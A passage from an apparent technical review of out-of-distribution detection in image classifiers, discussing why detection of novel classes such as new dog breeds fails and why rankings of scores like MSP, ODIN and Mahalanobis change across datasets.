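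The direction in which a novel class differs from a known class is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses, but detection can be almost as hard when the two are nearly perpendicular. Suppose a classifier is trained on dogs and vehicles, and cats are the novel class. The first feature separates animals from machines, and the second measures muzzle length. Dogs average (4, 1), cats (4, −1) and vehicles (−4, 0), and each feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Cats and dogs are only a quarter of a standard deviation apart along the line the classifier uses, so MSP detects cats with an AUROC of about 57%. The distance to the nearest known class average uses both features and reaches about 82%.

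Long and colleagues state their conclusion for "any post-hoc OOD detection method", which is too broad for this example. The theorem covers scores computed from the network's outputs, and a score computed from its features can do better if those features retain information about muzzle length. But a deep network may not retain this information, because muzzle length does not help distinguish dogs from vehicles.

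Their experiment on real photographs suggests that networks often discard such information. They trained one ResNet-18 on 100 dog breeds as separate classes, and another with those breeds merged into a single "dog" class alongside 99 classes of other objects. They then tested how well both networks detected 26 new breeds. The last column shows how well the network with the merged class detected 20 new kinds of object. All figures are AUROCs in per cent.

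| Score | New breeds, separate breed labels | New breeds, one "dog" label | New objects, one "dog" label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 73.2 | 50.8 | 82.4 |
| Energy | 74.9 | 51.5 | 81.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 74.1 | 50.0 | 77.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 75.4 | 48.4 | 81.1 |

Relative Mahalanobis takes an image's distance to the nearest class and subtracts its distance to the training data as a whole. With a single "dog" label, the feature-based scores are also at chance, although the theorem doesn't cover them. None of the ten scores tested exceeded 52.3%.

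More detailed labels also help detect other new classes. In the 2026 revision, most scores reached an AUROC above 95% on non-dog objects when the network had learned separate breeds, compared with about 80% for the network with the merged class. When Long and colleagues merged ImageNet-1K's classes into broader groups, the best detection result got worse on every test set.

One proposal is to restrict tests to new classes that differ from the known ones within S. This would make a failed test easier to interpret, but it would also exclude cases that matter to users. Calling a cat a covariate shift doesn't help someone who wants the dog-and-vehicle system to flag cats. The practical remedy is to add more detailed labels to the training data.

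The theorem also implies that a classifier should not react to blur or noise that leaves an image unchanged within S, but the results on ImageNet-C show that real networks do. To measure how much of the difference remains in the features, Long and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate known images from each test set. The probe scored 98.7% for ImageNet-C, 96.8% for SSB-hard and 93.6% for NINCO. The researchers suggest that training on ImageNet-1K makes networks sensitive to factors they were not meant to learn.

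Long and colleagues take the large gap on SSB-hard, where the best of the ten detectors reached only 77.2%, as a sign that better scores are possible. But the probe, like the oracle of Li, Lu and colleagues, learns from examples of the new images. It can also learn to separate images that are wrongly counted as novel, so a high score doesn't show that a test set is free of them.

The probe reached 66.5% on ImageNet-V2, but Gabetni and colleagues separated the same images from ImageNet with an AUROC of 96.3% using the middle of a vision transformer. Difficulty therefore depends on the network and layer as well as the two sets of images.

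### Why rankings of detectors change

If difficulty has several sources, a score that handles one well may do badly on another. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on 16 pairs of known and novel datasets, using a ResNet-34 and no OOD images for tuning. Both ODIN and Mahalanobis beat MSP on 14 pairs, and Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12. No score was best on every pair, though MSP was clearly the weakest.

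The ranking of the methods changed when Tajwar and colleagues used only a tenth of the training data. ODIN beat Mahalanobis on 13 dataset pairs, and Mahalanobis beat MSP on only seven. They attribute this to the covariance matrix, which is difficult to estimate from few images. With 512 features, the matrix has more than 130,000 separate entries, but a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is just 5,000 images.

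They also constructed two artificial datasets to show that more data or better tuning can't remove the inconsistency. In one, the novel points are far from all the known points and from the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier is more confident about them than about the known points, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point gives 100%. In the other, the novel points are near the boundary but also close to a few stray known points. MSP then reaches 100% and the distance score only 32.5%.

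The experiments on real images were small, covering three known datasets and three existing methods, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but later results on ImageNet mostly confirm the conclusion. In the 2026 revision of *Semantic or Covariate?*, GradNorm ranked third of ten on iNaturalist and last on NINCO, while the nearest-neighbour score ranked third on Textures and last on SSB-hard. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score gave the best single detector with one pre-trained transformer but often did worse than other scores on other networks. Yang and colleagues found with failure detection that the labelling rule can also change the ranking.

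SCALE is a partial exception, since it led on all five novel-class sets for ImageNet-1K, but those results come from a single network. With a ResNet-18 trained on other dog breeds, SCALE scored 70.6% on the new breeds, below MSP's 73.2%.
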